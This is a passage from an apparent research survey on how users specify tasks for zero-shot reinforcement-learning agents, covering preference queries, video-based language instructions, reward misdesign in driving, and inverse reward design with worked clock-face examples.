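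A user can therefore write "walk forward at 0.7 meters per second" without mentioning the ankles, because the developers have already accounted for them. In Bayesian terms, the developers assumed that part of the reward is the same in every task and built that part into the policies. This protects users from omissions that the developers foresaw, but it can interfere with tasks that require unusual movements.

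When a robot follows a recorded motion, choosing the recording specifies the task. The G1 robot followed walks, dances, fighting moves and sports, including some that Li and colleagues reconstructed from ordinary video. Over six motions, the average joint error was 1.14 on the robot and 0.80 in a simulator with varied dynamics. A recording is an exact target, but not always the intended one. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out that some recordings contain flickering joints or body parts that pass through each other, which no physical body can reproduce.

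Later observations can help with such tasks without changing the reward. Li and colleagues fixed an extra 4 kilograms to the robot's torso and had it hold a pose on one leg. It lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds with the original task vector, but stood for more than 15 seconds with a vector that they found by search. The added weight changed the robot's body but not the target pose.

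### Tasks the user cannot specify in advance

Many people can recognize what they want but cannot write it down. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives ride comfort as an example. A passenger can say which of two suspension settings feels better, but no formula captures the feeling. A zero-shot agent therefore cannot compute z until the passenger has answered some questions.

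Electricity prices, the earlier example of a black-box reward, can meet the assumption if the supplier publishes tomorrow's prices today and the agent's state includes the time of day. If nobody can predict the prices, or the user's needs change, even a reward description that was perfect at the start goes out of date, as it did for Walker when the target speed drifted.

When the agent has to judge success from camera images, a program that recognizes success can label stored images before the agent acts. The task then has a known reward formula, though the formula may be wrong. If a person has to judge the images, labelling thousands of them in advance would take hours.

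Comparisons between behaviors need far fewer answers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 60 comparisons, plus a small initial set, to train a small neural network to predict the reward. The answer to each comparison was which of two recorded 50-step stretches was better. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible networks and picks the pair whose answer should be most informative.

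Zhou and Biyik tested their method on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. A computer answered the preference questions using the true reward, with some random errors. To see whether the learned rewards were good enough to act on, they used them to train policies from stored data. Averaged over the tasks, these policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. When a crowd of people answered the questions instead, neither their method nor the alternatives predicted the preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement between the people, since the method assumes a single set of preferences.

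Their procedure also shows how a preference task could fit the assumption. After the questions end, the learned network can compute a reward for any stored state, and a zero-shot agent could calculate z from these rewards as it would from a formula. Zhou and Biyik trained a new policy for each task instead of using a zero-shot agent. They label each state with the average reward over 100 networks drawn from their distribution. This average approximates the posterior mean reward, so by Proposition 2 it is the right reward to optimize if the user will answer no more questions. If the user is still available, the agent may do better by asking again.

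Instructions in words are in between. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RLZero*, argue that people often can't predict what behavior a reward function will produce, and let the user describe the behavior instead. Their system works in three steps:

- A video model generates a sequence of images that fits the instruction.
- The system matches these images to observations from the agent's own environment.
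- A pre-trained agent imitates the resulting sequence, using a formula for the task vector instead of further training.

The earlier version of the paper, *RLZero* (2024), says that training the video generator requires no text labels for the tasks. An existing model that relates video to language connects the user's words to the images. *RLZero* reports that the system produced behaviors from instructions on a variety of tasks and could also imitate videos of bodies unlike its own, such as those on YouTube.

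After the first step, the agent has a precise target and can act as if the reward were known. But the video shows only one interpretation of the instruction. If a user tells the clock-face agent to go to "the quarter", that could equally well mean 3 or 9 o'clock. Starting from 12, an agent that commits to 3 o'clock earns 7.29 if that is correct and 0 if it isn't, for an average of 3.65, and no fixed policy does better. If the user tells the agent on arrival that it has gone to the wrong place, it can walk to 9 o'clock and earn 3.87, which raises the average to 5.58. Asking before setting out would raise it to 7.29. With the video model, the user doesn't see that there was a choice, because the agent receives a single target with no sign that another was just as likely.

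### A precise reward that is wrong

A user can also write an exact formula that doesn't express what they want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They developed eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly all the functions they could test. One check compares the reward for a drive that ends in a crash with the reward for staying parked. Another calculates the crash rate at which the reward function rates driving and staying parked equally.

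Suppose a reward formula gives 1 point per kilometer and −10 points for a crash. A car that drives 20 kilometers and then crashes scores 10, while a parked car scores 0. The formula favors driving over parking as long as the car covers more than 10 kilometers per crash. Each number may look reasonable by itself, and the mistake appears only when one adds up the points for a whole trip.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how such mistakes arise. Experts usually write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. In computational experiments, a reward that worked best with one learning algorithm could work badly with another or with different settings. Booth and colleagues then watched experts design rewards and found that they overfit their rewards in the same way. The experts also tended to rate how good each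 situation was by itself, although the agent maximizes total reward over time.

Suppose a task on the clock face ends when the agent reaches 3 o'clock, and the user gives 1 point there and 0.5 at 2 o'clock for getting close. The ranking is sensible, but an agent starting at 12 o'clock earns 4.05 by going to 2 o'clock and staying there, and only 1.13 by finishing the task.

Zero-shot agents make trial and error much faster. At 12 seconds per attempt, a user could try a hundred reward formulas in 20 minutes, whereas each once required a new training run. This should make obvious mistakes easier to find. But the user may end up with a formula that works only because of this agent's features and training errors, much as the experts' rewards depended on their algorithms.

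Fine-tuning on the observed reward doesn't correct a reward that the user specified wrongly. If the user enters 3 o'clock but means 4, the agent observes exactly the rewards the formula predicts, so it gets no evidence that the user meant 4. Methods like OpTI-BFM or LoLA would only make the agent better at the task the user entered by mistake.

The video comparisons by Tirinzoni and colleagues show that a higher return on the stated reward may benefit the user little. TD3 earned an average return of 250 on the 45 formulas and FB-CPR earned 152, but raters judged that the two completed the tasks about equally often. The raters found FB-CPR more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. The formulas did not reward natural movement. FB-CPR moved naturally because its training favored movements like those in the recordings.

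### Treating the formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the agent treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that the designer chose it because it led to good behavior in the situations the designer had in mind:

P(stated | intended) ∝ exp(β × intended return of the behavior that the stated reward produces there)

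A larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the agent a posterior distribution over intended rewards.

Suppose a user tests the formula "1 at 3 o'clock, 0 elsewhere" with an agent that starts at 12 and walks through 1 and 2. Before seeing the formula, the agent assigns a 10 percent probability to a penalty of 5 at 1 o'clock. If the penalty is real, the agent earns 2.79 in the test with the plain formula and 3.87 with one that includes the penalty, as in the earlier example of the two routes to 3 o'clock. With β = 1 and only these two formulas available, the user would pick the plain one with probability 0.25 if the penalty is real and 0.97 if it isn't. After seeing the user pick the plain formula, the agent therefore lowers its probability of the penalty from 10 to about 3 percent.

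Suppose the possible penalty is at 6 o'clock instead. The agent doesn't go there in the test, so both formulas produce the same behavior and the user has no reason to prefer either. The probability of the penalty stays at 10 percent, so the posterior mean reward at 6 o'clock is −0.5. If the agent later starts at 9 o'clock, it can reach 3 in six steps through either 12 or 6. The two routes are equally good under the formula, but the route through 12 is better under the posterior mean.

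A pre-trained agent could use this method without any change by computing z from the posterior mean of the intended reward instead of the formula. Proposition 2 applies because the agent cannot observe the intended reward. But the mean doesn't protect the agent if the unknown value at 6 o'clock is as likely to be 5 as −5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their agent plan for the bad cases in the posterior. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for terrain with grass and dirt, and the agent later encounters lava, which the designer hadn't thought of. An agent that follows the formula literally may cross the lava, while the cautious agent goes around it.

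Neither approach tells the agent the lava's true reward; only the user can. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study which questions to ask the user. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, and they assume that a person watching several things at once will neglect some of them. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and away from the laptop but forget how close it comes to people. The robot would then draw firm but wrong conclusions about the neglected feature.

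The reward in their model is a weighted sum of features, so the weights play the role of the task vector. If Φ_A and Φ_B are the feature totals of two motions, the probability that the person prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(−β z·(Φ_A − Φ_B)))

When a person compares two motions, the answer gives information only about features in which the motions differ. The robot first estimates which features the teacher neglected. It discards its conclusions about those features, keeps what it has learned about the others, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so questions about them are the most informative.

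In simulation, with ten demonstrations and one or two of the four relevant features neglected, this improved the robot's choice of motions over the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one setting. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer ten questions for each task. Discarding the misleading conclusions and telling people which feature to attend to each improved the learned reward, and doing both helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, whereas a deployed robot would have to infer this and could be wrong.

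Directing people's attention also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. Answers about a single feature contain no information about how much it matters compared with the others, so the robot eventually gave it too much weight. Some participants similarly complained that they wanted to balance the features themselves.

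The participants watched simulated motions because running arbitrary motions on a real robot would be unsafe. With a safety filter, a real robot would show only acceptable behavior, and a reward learned from such examples tends to overrate behavior that people reject. A zero-shot agent that learned from a user's reactions during deployment would face the same problem.

How much the agent learns from a person's answer depends on its model of that person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, when a robot learns from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in this model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The errors were less severe in its experiments, which covered several human biases and environments, and the inferred reward consistently improved as the human model became more accurate.
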